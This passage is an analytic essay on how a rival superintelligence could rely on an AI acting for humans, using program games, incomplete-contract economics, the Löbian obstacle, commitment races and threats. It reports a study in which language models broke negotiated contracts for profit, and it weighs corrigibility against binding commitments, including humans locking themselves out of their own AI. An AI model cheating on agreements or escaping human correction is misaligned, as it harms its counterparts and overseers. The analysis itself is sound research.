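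Another option is to specify who decides what happens in the gaps. A standard result in the economics of incomplete contracts is that the parties' total gains are largest when control goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect those gains most. The rival needs to know the representative's goals if the representative decides, but not if the rival itself or a jointly designed enforcer does.

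The parties could also appoint a judge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, compares contracts to radio signals with enough redundancy for a listener to reconstruct what was lost. It finds that AI is very good at filling in missing terms in human-written contracts. Its recommendations concern agreements between humans, and a contract between two superintelligences with nothing in common might not contain the same redundancy.

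### How large a gap the rival can accept

The earlier calculation of when a rival should cooperate can also show when gaps matter. A rival that relies on the representative gains 2 if the representative keeps the agreement and loses *L* if it doesn't. A rival that stays out gets 0. If the representative complies with probability *q*, the average gain from relying on it is 2*q* − *L*(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* exceeds *L*/(2 + *L*). With *L* = 10, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%.

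Now suppose the rival has verified that the representative will comply in a share *v* of the situations that might arise, counting likelier situations for more. In the rest, it thinks the representative will comply with probability *c*. For situations the agreement doesn't cover, "comply" here means doing something the rival would have accepted had the agreement mentioned it. The overall probability of compliance is *q* = *v* + (1 − *v*)*c*, so the rival should rely on the representative if

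*c* > 1 − 2 / [(2 + *L*)(1 − *v*)].

With *L* = 10 and 70% of situations verified, *c* has to exceed about 44%. With 90% verified, the rival should rely on the representative even if it is sure of being cheated in every other situation, so it doesn't need to know anything about the representative's goals. The table gives the lowest acceptable *c* for other cases.

| Loss if cheated | 50% verified | 70% verified | 90% verified |
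|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **10** | 67% | 44% | 0% |
| **100** | 96% | 93% | 80% |

The calculation understates the confidence the rival needs, partly because it assumes that situations arise by chance. A representative that wanted to cheat could steer events towards unverified situations. If it could raise their share from 10% to 30%, the rival would need 44% confidence again.

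It also assumes that being cheated causes the same loss in every situation, although the loss could be greatest in the situations nobody thought to mention. If the loss in those situations is 50 and the rival has verified 90% of situations, *c* has to exceed about 62%.

Checking conduct alone is therefore enough for a narrow agreement with modest losses, particularly if the representative can't bring about the situations the check doesn't cover. An agreement to divide the universe for a million years is broad and risks large losses, so the rival would also need some estimate of *c*. The representative's goals are an obvious source for one.

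### Predicting conduct from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying a system has goals when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They take a possible goal and consider policies that achieve it to different degrees but are otherwise as random as possible. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour and measure how much better it predicts that behaviour than a random guess.

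In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, with cheese at one end. A guesser who knows nothing gives each direction a probability of one half and scores the natural logarithm of that, −0.69. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, a guesser who knows this scores −0.50 on average, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions.

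Knowing the representative's goal would help a rival predict what it will do in new situations. Someone who knows that a mouse wants the cheese can guess where it will go when the cheese moves or the maze changes, but a list of its past turns wouldn't help them with a new maze. Similarly, a rival that knew what the representative wanted could estimate what it would do about a drifting star that the agreement never mentioned.

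Predictable behaviour needn't be welcome, though. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, as MacDermott and colleagues note. Learning the representative's goals makes the rival's estimate of *c* more accurate, but could also lower it. Suppose that *L* is 10, the rival has verified 70% of situations and it starts with *c* at 50%. Relying on the representative is then worth 0.2 on average. If the rival learns that the representative cares only about human benefit and would exploit most gaps to get it, *c* might fall to 20%. Relying on it would then be worth −0.88 on average, so the rival would stay out. An aligned representative therefore gains from revealing its goals only if those goals include dealing fairly with outsiders, or if the rival had expected something worse.

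The rival also can't easily predict the representative's behaviour in the gaps from its behaviour elsewhere. The goals "benefit humans within the terms of the agreement" and "benefit humans within the terms and spirit of the agreement" recommend the same actions wherever the terms are clear and differ only in the gaps. No amount of verified conduct in the clear cases would show the rival which goal the representative has. The rival would need evidence from situations like the gaps, or a way to read goals directly from the weights. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives reasons to doubt that reading a mechanism can objectively identify goals, and the interpretability methods described earlier are far from doing so for large models.

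Signing an agreement is even weaker evidence, at least for today's AIs. Sajja and colleagues had pairs of language models negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several simulated weeks, with random prices, spoilage and delivery losses. When partnered with a cooperative program, the models broke the contract for extra profit in 16% to 90% of runs, and making the contract easier to satisfy didn't stop them. Telling them not to break it, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned much less.

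In the calculation above, a rival with 10 to lose can tolerate cheating up to about 17% of the time, so it would accept a rate of 13.1%. A rival with 100 to lose can tolerate just under 2%, so even 2.8% would be too much. The 13.1% and 2.8% rates come from current models in a business game, so they are a poor guide to superintelligences. They do suggest that a rival should look at the representative's standing instructions as well as its signature.

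The models also rarely added clauses for unexpected events unless the researchers prompted them to. In one highly uncertain environment, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides.

### Agreeing on terms

Goals also matter before there is any agreement to keep. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious deal, but *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies cases where the sides prefer different deals. In its main example, two people who prefer different slots send AI assistants to schedule a meeting. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both people get a payoff of 0.

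| | Payoffs if both assistants choose it |
|---|---|
| **Slot 1** | 3, 1 |
| **Slot 2** | 1, 3 |
| **Slot 3** | 1, 1 |

The assistants can read each other's code perfectly and still fail to meet. Suppose each person thinks the other has probably sent a program that demands its favourite slot but gives in to an opponent that never does. The best response is to send a program that never gives in. If both people reason this way, one assistant insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2. Reading each other's code doesn't help the assistants, because each person had to guess which program the other would submit.

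DiGiovanni and colleagues solve this by adding a second stage. Each program works out what both would do by default. If the result is wasteful and both name the same improvement, they switch to it. Here both could name slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of 0. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, no player does worse by being willing to renegotiate up to the point where each gets the lowest payoff it could get from any deal that wastes nothing. In the example, that payoff is 1 for each person, the same as slot 3.

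The programs need to use both people's payoffs to recognise slot 3 as an improvement for both. The paper assumes everyone knows these payoffs, but a rival and a representative might not know each other's. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how that can lead to war. In its example, one country offers to divide a territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. If it thinks the other side is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent rejects it and fights.

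The private information could equally be about goals. Suppose a rival and a representative dispute a territory worth 1, each would win a war with probability one half, and fighting would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.1. If the representative cares a lot about avoiding casualties, fighting would reduce its own payoff by 0.4, so it will accept any share above 0.1. If it cares less, fighting would reduce its payoff by only 0.1, and it will reject any share below 0.4.

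The rival can offer slightly more than 0.4 and keep about 0.6 for certain. Or it can offer slightly more than 0.1, keeping about 0.9 if the representative dreads casualties and getting 0.4 from a war if it doesn't. The low offer is better on average if the rival thinks the chance of facing a representative that doesn't dread casualties is below 60%. If the rival makes the low offer and does face one, they fight, although an equal split would have left both better off than war.

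Claiming to be tough won't prevent this, because a representative that dreads casualties would make the same claim. DiGiovanni and Clifton study programs that reveal private information only to programs that reveal theirs in return and keep to the agreed deal. They prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome in which each side gets at least its punishment payoff, if no one can disclose anything false. So the rival may have good reason to verify some of the representative's goals before it signs. It needs to know how much the representative values the things under negotiation, which takes much less information than knowing whether the representative's goals match those of humans.

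The two sides can sometimes bargain without this knowledge. If the rival names its terms and the representative accepts, the rival learns that the representative prefers the deal to no deal, which may be enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest building AIs in modules, so that one side can show the code for its strategy without exposing its private information. Building a joint successor would require more information, because the successor would have to contain the values of every party it served.

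### Whether human values make an AI harder to predict

None of these works addresses whether alignment itself makes an AI easier or harder to predict. There are arguments for both answers, but they rest on conjecture.

The argument that an AI representing humans is harder to predict than a paperclip maximiser starts with the complexity of human values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these values "highly variable and deeply contextual", and think that building a community's particular values into an AI is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, whether a robot should break a vase to deliver boxes faster depends on whether the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, and on whether the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods. A rival can predict a paperclip maximiser by working out which option leads to the most paperclips, which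 could be very difficult but has a definite answer. To predict the representative, it has to know what humans would want, and humans may disagree about that.

Asking for proof of alignment might therefore achieve little. If perfect alignment requires a complete contract that nobody can write, a rival that relies on alignment to fill the gaps in an agreement is relying on another incomplete contract.

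Humans have left an enormous written record of how they behave, including how they interpret treaties and when they break them. A rival has nothing comparable for a new AI with unfamiliar goals. Humans also often value keeping promises for its own sake, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't, though they have broken many treaties.

Disagreement about human values also matters only if it affects how the representative acts. Suppose the rival considers three accounts of what the representative might value. In the first, which it gives a 50% probability, the representative always respects the spirit of the agreement. In the second, at 30%, it does so 60% of the time, and in the third, at 20%, it never does. The rival's estimate of *c* is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 68%. If the rival stands to lose 10, that is just enough even if it has verified the representative's conduct in only half of all situations.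 If it stands to lose 100, that isn't enough even if it has verified 90% of them. The rival can reach both conclusions without deciding which account is right.

The representative can also have vague values and a precise policy. It could adopt a simple rule for gaps, such as leaving anything disputed as it was until both sides agree, and follow the rule even when humans would benefit from an exception. Humans would lose something in those cases, but the rival could check the rule without having to resolve any arguments about human values. Alignment probably makes an AI's goals harder to state, but a representative that wanted rivals to rely on it could keep its conduct from becoming much harder to predict as a result.

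A rival might still care about alignment, because humans would presumably try to replace their representative if they discovered that it didn't share their goals. Its agreements might not survive the replacement.

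## Human orders, updates and successors after the check

A rival that has verified the representative's program may still fail to predict what it does, because an AI that acts for humans presumably takes orders from them. The programs in program games receive only the other players' programs, but the representative also receives whatever its humans tell it next year or in a thousand years. Nobody can read those orders in its code, because the people who will give them haven't decided on them yet.

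### Orders as an input

Write the representative's action as

*a* = π(*s*, *o*),

where π is its policy, *s* is the situation and *o* is the latest human order, which may be no order at all. A rival that understands the representative's weights perfectly knows π, but it doesn't know *o*. Suppose π amounts to "respect the border unless humans order otherwise". The rival could understand this completely and still have no idea whether the border will hold.

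Let *K*(*s*) be the set of actions that keep the agreement in situation *s*. The rival can estimate how likely each order is and add up the probabilities of those that lead to an action in *K*(*s*). Otherwise it has to prove that no order can make the AI break the agreement, meaning that π(*s*, *o*) is in *K*(*s*) for every possible order *o*.

Small risks add up if the rival relies on prediction. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that humans order a breach and the representative obeys. The agreement then has a 0.99*ᵀ* chance of lasting *T* years. A rival that would lose 10 from a breach needs that chance to be above 83%, so it should sign for at most 18 years. A rival that would lose 100 should sign for only one year.

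A rival superintelligence might be very good at forecasting what humans will do, but over long periods their orders to their representative depend on who comes to power and what people discover. Simulating the representative doesn't help unless the rival also simulates the humans, because a copy that is never ordered to cheat will behave well.

The humans also have a motive to give that order, because cheating gets them 3 instead of 2. If they decide to do so privately, the representative's code doesn't change, so the rival can't detect the decision. Undetectable deviations of this kind rule out cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' model. A representative that obeys every order is therefore no easier to rely on than one whose code nobody can read. Humans tend to argue about such decisions beforehand, which might give the rival some warning, but a single person with the right password might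 give the order without discussing it.

The rival can prove that orders can't do harm only if the representative contains a filter. The representative would carry out an order if the resulting action is in *K*(*s*) and otherwise take a default action that is also in *K*(*s*). Humans could still order anything the agreement allows, and the rival would have to understand only the filter. The filter would also protect humans against a rival that wanted an excuse to retaliate and forged an order to break the agreement. But the filter needs a clear definition of *K*(*s*), which incomplete agreements don't provide.

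Some orders, such as "Install this new version", replace the policy π instead of asking for an action. A filter that lets every update through therefore provides no protection.

### Correction against commitment

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Humans have good reason to want this even from an aligned representative, because they may not be certain that it is aligned. But if they can change it however they like, they can make it break its agreements.

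Wei Dai (2019) writes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that a corrigible AI, one that humans can shut down or change, seemingly can't merge into a single agent with an AI that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. He adds that he had raised this several times and wasn't sure whether anyone agreed. He doesn't explain why the merger would fail, but if the merged agent obeys the humans, the other AI has put its own share under human control, and if it doesn't, the humans have lost the power to correct it.

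Dai worries that a safety method that removes an AI's ability to coordinate would put it at a disadvantage, because that ability is probably an important part of what makes an AI competitive. He makes a related point against the economist Robin Hanson, who compared humans among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees mostly need their hosts to respect property rights, and Hanson thought humans would be comfortable if the robots used the same law with them as with each other. Dai replies that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. A corrigible representative could then face a single merged bloc and have no shared law to appeal to.

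"Impossible" seems too strong for agreements short of a merger, because shutting an AI down is different from redirecting it. If an agreement only requires the representative to stay out of the rival's territory, a representative that humans have switched off still complies, so humans could keep an off switch without worrying the rival much. But using the switch would break an agreement to maintain stations or make payments, unless another machine took over those duties. Humans could also keep the power to change everything except the filter.

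The humans can't keep the power to undo the agreement. They would most want to correct their AI representative if they discovered that it had misjudged what they wanted and given away something they treasured. But any power to take that thing back would also let them cheat the rival.

The restriction also has to be physical. Humans who own the machine can edit the AI's weights whatever its filter does, so the rival would want attestation and some evidence that the owners can't bypass the restriction. Humans would have to lock themselves out of their own AI. A misaligned AI posing as their representative would ask for the same thing, so they would need to be very sure of their AI before they agreed.

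### Mandates, ratification and fixed terms

Human institutions have long used negotiators who answer to someone else, and their practices suggest some compromises. Under a limited mandate, humans decide in advance what the representative may give away, and it can make binding agreements within those limits without asking. Under ratification, it negotiates freely, but no agreement is binding until humans approve it. Under a fixed term without override, the agreement lasts for a set period, and no human order can break it before it expires.

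| | Cost to humans in control | Cost to rivals in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited mandate** | They can't reject a bad deal that is within the limits | They must check that the mandate is genuine and that humans can't withdraw it after signing |
| **Ratification** | They can't change their minds after approving | They don't know whether there is a deal until humans decide |
| **Fixed term** | They can't correct a mistake until the term ends | They know nothing about what happens afterwards |

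The rival seems to lose nothing by waiting for humans to ratify, provided that it does nothing irreversible before they decide. It gets 2 if they approve and 0 if they don't. But humans might take months, and two rivals could reach an agreement with each other in the meantime. The humans may also be unable to understand what they are approving. In Ruthenis's scenario, humans couldn't tell whether a treaty between superintelligences contained their values. Here they could at least ask their representative, but they would then be relying on the AI whose work they were supposed to check.

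A mandate removes the delay. For example, humans might allow the representative to give up as much as half of the uninhabited galaxies but nothing within a thousand light years of Earth. But they have to set these limits before they know what is on offer, and accept that the representative may give up everything the limits allow.

If an agreement has a fixed term of 50 years, and both sides know that striking first when it expires would be advantageous, they will spend the last years preparing. A side that expects to be weaker when the term ends may prefer to fight now. The agreement therefore has to restrict those preparations or leave both sides able to defend themselves when it expires. A fixed term also suits some concessions better than others. A rival can stay out of a region for 50 years and then return, but it can't easily give back matter that it has turned into paperclips.

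Humans can combine these arrangements. If there is time, they probably sacrifice the least by ratifying a single agreement of known length, because they see its terms before they give up control and know when they will get it back. A mandate makes more sense when the rivals won't wait. In either case, the rivals still can't see what humans will order later, so they rely on a period in which those orders can't affect the agreement.

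### Why an agent struggles to vouch for its successor

Over a long agreement, the representative will probably change even if humans never order it to. It may improve itself or hand its work to a successor, meaning any later system that takes over its resources or decisions, including a modified version of the representative. The rival has to know whether the agreement will still hold after the change.

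In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents can approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise this runs into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in some formal system *T* that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*. The successor will be cleverer and will meet situations that its maker can't foresee, so the maker can't check its actions one at a time. It needs a general argument:

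1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Every action the successor takes will therefore be safe.

The maker has to prove all of this in *T*, and it gets stuck on line 2. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The maker would have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions is safe, which would leave little point in building a smarter successor. So an agent that acts on *T*'s proofs can't approve a successor that does the same.

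An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let *T*₀ be Peano Arithmetic, let *T*₁ add the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₂ can approve a successor that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The agent that uses *T*₀ can't approve a successor of this kind that also uses *T*₀. If the representative upgraded itself once a year during a million-year agreement, it would have to start at about *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

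The representative and a rival can't solve this by each having a system that proves that whatever the other's system proves is true. If they could, the representative's system could verify that the rival's system proves the representative's to be consistent, and so prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent system of this strength. At most one side can therefore have this general kind of trust in the other's proofs, but two FairBots can cooperate without it.

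A narrow agreement doesn't need it either. Suppose the filter compares every ship's destination with a line on a map. The representative can prove that the filter gives correct answers, because the proof only has to cover one short procedure, not everything *T* might ever prove. A successor that keeps the filter and can't bypass it will respect the line, however it reasons about everything else. The obstacle returns when the successor has to judge for itself whether an unforeseen action is acceptable.

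The Löbian obstacle may be a bigger problem for humans than for the rival. The rival may only need each successor to keep the filter. Humans need each successor to go on sharing their goals in situations nobody has thought of, and no simple filter can guarantee that.

Later work has tried to avoid the obstacle by giving up strict proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but the paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. Roughly, an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Such an agent could be an attractive partner, because if keeping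 its word was part of the best policy when it signed, it wouldn't reconsider after learning that it could cheat safely.

These results are about idealised agents. When trust in each change rests on anything less than proof, the risk from each must be very small for the policy to survive a long series of them. If the representative modified itself a billion times and each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its policy, the original policy would almost certainly be lost. To keep a 99% chance of preserving it, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion.

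### Checking again after every update

The rival could instead examine each new version before that version replaces the current one. It would then reason about one existing program rather than every possible successor, and it could use stronger axioms than that program does.

But each check may be as hard as the first, and mistakes accumulate here too. If each update has a 0.01% chance of being a disguised breach that passes the check, the chance that no such breach gets through in 1,000 updates is about 90%. That is high enough for a rival with 10 to lose, but not for one with 100.

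Repeated checks also give the rival something close to a veto over the representative's development. The rival could delay an urgent repair or demand a concession for approving it. Humans could be free to switch the representative off at any moment, so that they can act at once if they discover a dangerous fault, but need the rival's check before they start a new version. They would have no representative in the meantime.

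The parties can reduce the number of checks by putting the filter in a module outside the network. The representative could then update the network freely, and the rival would have to check again only if somebody wanted to change the module or its connections.

Checking again after an update is useful only if the rival can still respond when the new version fails the check. This works when each side delivers a little at a time, because the rival can stop delivering. If the rival has already handed over half a galaxy, it will find out too late that the new version cheats.

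### Building a new agent together

All of these methods leave the representative in control of its own side's resources, so it remains a risk to the rival. The parties could avoid this by building a new agent together and giving it all their resources.

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies, which can either trade, by repeatedly bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge. Merged companies must keep working to get their managers and staff to serve the owners' interests. A newly built AI wouldn't have this problem if it pursued a weighted average of the original AIs' goals. Each original AI would have to verify that it does so only once, during construction, and Dai thinks that would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

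He is probably right that joint construction would show both parties which program is running, since both can watch every part go in and neither has to trust a machine that the other built in private. But it would help them predict what the program will do only if they can design an agent that is both capable enough and readable. If they train the new agent as developers train current AIs, its weights will be as hard to read as any other network's.

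Using a new agent to carry out a deal doesn't enlarge the set of possible deals. Suppose each of two parties names a joint plan and a fallback action. If they name the same plan, the new agent carries it out. Otherwise, each party takes its fallback action. As in the folk theorem for programs, a plan can be stable if it gives each party at least its punishment payoff. The parties still have to bargain over which plan to name.

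#### Handing over the resources

Neither party wants to hand over its resources first, but they could remove the risk by building the new agent so that, if only one party transfers, it acts as that party would have acted alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the representative then never loses by transferring. If both transfer, the new agent cooperates on behalf of both, and each gets 2. If only the representative transfers, the new agent defects on its behalf, and the representative gets 0 against a rival that defects, the same as if it had held back. If only the rival transfers, the new agent defects for the rival, and the representative again gets at most 0.

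This works only if the new agent can tell whether a transfer is complete. Suppose each side controls 100 units and the new agent divides whatever it receives equally. If humans hand over everything but the rival hides 10 units, each side gets 95 back and the rival has 105 in total. The rival might also use the hidden units for an attack. Transferring resources gradually would limit what either side can lose at each step, but it wouldn't reveal a reserve that one of them never declared.

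Some resources are hard to hand over. A party that gives away a password still knows it, so the new agent has to change every password it receives. A hidden copy of the old representative matters less if it no longer controls any resources, but the new agent would have to make sure of that. Parties in different star systems can't easily watch the same building site, and might have to send machines they trust to watch on their behalf.

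Humans, rather than their representative, control much of what matters on their side, including land, governments and armies. Unless they transfer these too, the rival has joined forces only with the representative, and the humans remain a separate party that can give orders to whatever they kept. Joint construction removes human orders as an input to the agent that holds the resources, but only to the extent that humans have given those resources up.

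#### What goes into the new agent

A merged agent also needs goals. If these are a weighted average of the representative's goals and the rival's, the rival has to check the scale of the human part as well as its weight. If the representative multiplies all its scores for outcomes by 10, its own preferences don't change, but its goals count ten times as much in the average. The rival doesn't have to check whether the human part matches what humans really want, which is a problem for the humans.

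The average can also produce a lopsided result. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, each worth 1 to whichever side gets it, and the human part has weight *w*. If humans get *x* galaxies, the agent maximises

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(100 − *x*).

With *w* at 0.49, the best *x* is 0, so humans get nothing. Humans could also get nothing with equal weights if a galaxy makes many paperclips but produces human welfare less efficiently. The parties could draw the weights at random, but a representative as cautious as the humans it acts for wouldn't want to risk losing the universe on the draw. It would do better to write fixed shares into the agent, or to use scores that rise more slowly as a side gets more, so that the agent has a reason to give something to both.

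A trained network may not have its goals in a form that anyone can copy into a successor. The parties might be able to isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and have the new agent maximise the average of the two outputs. This could fail if those parts are too entangled with the rest of the network, and human values are a poor first case for the method.

The parties can avoid the problem by building a narrower machine, like the jointly designed enforcers in the AI Futures Project's stories. Such an enforcer needs the terms of a treaty and the power to enforce them, but not a complete account of what anybody wants. Each side keeps its own AI and its own goals. Humans could keep correcting their representative, as long as the enforcer is strong enough to stop any version of it from breaking the treaty. The enforcer would still have to preserve the treaty through its own repairs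 and upgrades, so the parties would face the problem of successors again, but for one simpler machine that both sides can inspect.

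## What it costs to be readable

A rival that can read the representative's policy well enough to rely on its promises can also find out the least the representative would accept. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes a similar problem that Goethe faced. To learn what a publisher would pay for one of his poems, he left his minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

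### Leaders and followers

Suppose the representative and a rival have 10 units to divide. The rival makes a single offer, and if the representative refuses it, both get nothing. Transparency is one-sided, meaning the rival can read the representative's program but not vice versa.

If the program accepts any offer of at least 1, the rival offers 1 and keeps 9. If the program refuses anything below 5, the rival offers 5, because keeping 5 is better than getting nothing.

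Being readable can help a representative that would hold out for a large share, but it can hurt one that would accept a small share. Suppose the rival can't read the program and thinks there is an 80% chance that the representative would accept 1 and a 20% chance that it would hold out for 5. The rival offers 1, which gets it 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 on average, because offering 5 would get it only 5. A representative that holds out for 5 then gets nothing, although the rival would have offered it 5 after reading its program. If the rival thinks the two cases are equally likely, it offers 5, because offering 1 would get it only 4.5 on average. A representative that would have accepted 1 then gets 5, but it would have got only 1 if the rival had read its program.

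In economics, a leader is a party that visibly commits first, and a follower is the party that responds. In the standard example, two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each makes 4 and earns 16. If one firm can publicly commit first, it makes 6, the other's best reply is to make 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

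*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders that can commit only to a set of actions, such as a range of quantities. If the available sets are ranges that don't overlap, the leader's payoff is between what it would get by choosing at the same time as its rival and what it would get by committing fully. With other kinds of set, it can get less than in its worst equilibrium without commitment. A rival that reads only part of the representative's policy also learns a set of possible actions, so a partly readable policy may be worse for the representative than a hidden one.

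### Commitment races

By the same logic, a representative that refused anything below 9 would get 9, as long as the rival read the policy and then made its best reply. But the rival can do the same. If both submit programs that refuse anything below 6, the demands add up to 12 and both get nothing.

Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He calls agents that care only about consequences both bullies and cowards, because when the stakes outweigh their concern for their reputations, they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws out the steering wheel.

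An agent moves second if it knows the other's commitment when it makes its own choice, regardless of which acts earlier in time, so being able to read a rival can be a handicap. If the representative cares only about the outcome and reads a program that demands 9, it will settle for 1. A rival that foresees this will submit that program. The representative would do better to fix its own demand before reading the rival's program, but if both sides do this, neither notices that their demands clash.

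Demands can clash even when both sides are trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

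The two standards give different splits if, for example, the rival can use only 5 of the 10 units. Maximizing the product of the gains gives each side 5. If each side instead gets the same fraction of the most it could use, the representative gets 6⅔ (two thirds of 10) and the rival gets 3⅓ (two thirds of 5). If each side insists on the standard that favours it, they demand 11⅔ units in total, more than the 10 available.

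Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligences may not see this coming, because the incentive to commit early makes agents commit before they have thought enough to be very wise. He says he holds these claims weakly. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, argued that an agent could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and the post now claims only that its solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

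### Threats

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea, in 1956, that a bargainer can benefit from irreversibly committing to a conditional choice, such as "I will burn your fields unless you pay me." A rival that has the representative's weights can find out which threats work by testing thousands of them on copies of the system, then use the successful one that requires the fewest resources.

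An aligned representative may be especially exposed to threats, because threatening to make humans suffer only works on an AI that cares about human suffering. Kokotajlo writes that if a value-aligned AI ended up fighting agents with other values, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

Suppose rivals can demand 3 units and threaten 20 units of harm. If the representative considers each threat separately, it will yield, because losing 3 is better than losing 20, and every rival that reads this policy will make the threat. The representative could instead adopt a policy of never yielding, so that rivals who read it have nothing to gain by threatening.

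Let *f* be the share of rivals that threaten anyway and carry out the threat. The representative loses 20*f* units on average if it refuses and 3 if it yields, so refusing is better if *f* is below 15%. If the threatened harm were 300 units, *f* would have to be below 1%. Some rivals might carry out their threats because they had committed to them before reading the policy, or to impress other rivals. A paperclip maximiser might also benefit from the harm, for instance by turning the burnt fields into factories.

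A policy of never yielding to threats also needs a definition of a threat. Programs such as FairBot cooperate only with programs that cooperate in return, which could be interpreted as a threat to defect. A representative that ignored every such condition would lose the cooperation that program games make possible. If the two sides define threats differently, they can end up in the war that Kokotajlo describes.

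A softer policy limits the damage when deterrence fails. In the division of 10 units, the representative could accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the rival gains nothing by making them. If the rival offers 4 and keeps 6, the representative accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the rival averages slightly less than the 5 it would get from an equal split. If it offers 1 and keeps 9, the probability is slightly below 5/9. This policy deters a rival that reads it before choosing an offer. If the rival has already bound itself to demand 6, both sides still get nothing about one time in six.

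### Making conflict less destructive

All of these policies depend on some view of what each side deserves, but a safe Pareto improvement does not. It is a change to the game that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. The better option depends on how they would have played. The same is true of an ordinary compromise. If each player expects the other to swerve, neither will think a compromise improves on playing, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*.

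Their own example is a version of Chicken. Here the representative's payoff comes first.

| | Original game | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Representative dares, rival swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Representative swerves, rival dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the original game the rival can also concede, which gives the representative 8 and the rival 0. The rival never does this, because swerving always gives it more.

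Under the agreement, each side privately writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both have committed to act on the result. If the representative writes "dare" and the rival writes "swerve", the rival concedes and the representative gives it 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each side gets −2 on average.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which risks either side prefers to take, so both should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. If the representative would have won the contest, it still wins. The agreement doesn't decide who gets what, but a clash now leaves each side with −2 instead of −9.

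The gain comes from the 8 units that conceding creates and the original players never use. If the rival couldn't concede, every outcome except a crash would have the highest possible total, 6, and no payment between the two sides would produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling an outsider a claim that pays 24 if both write "dare". In that case the two sides take the 6 units instead of crashing and pay out 24, which leaves them with −9 each, the same as in a crash. They gain the price of the claim, which they keep whatever happens. If each side dares one time in six, the claim is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Superintelligences dividing the universe may have no outsider to sell to, although two separate groups of players could swap claims instead.

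The parties still have to choose among the possible improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements more common but tended to make that choice harder. A side that expects clashes to be mild might also start with a more aggressive policy, and a rival that anticipated this might refuse the agreement.

The agreement needs binding commitments, but these don't always require each side to read the other's program in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. Verifying afterwards is less useful if a broken promise leaves one side too weak to respond.

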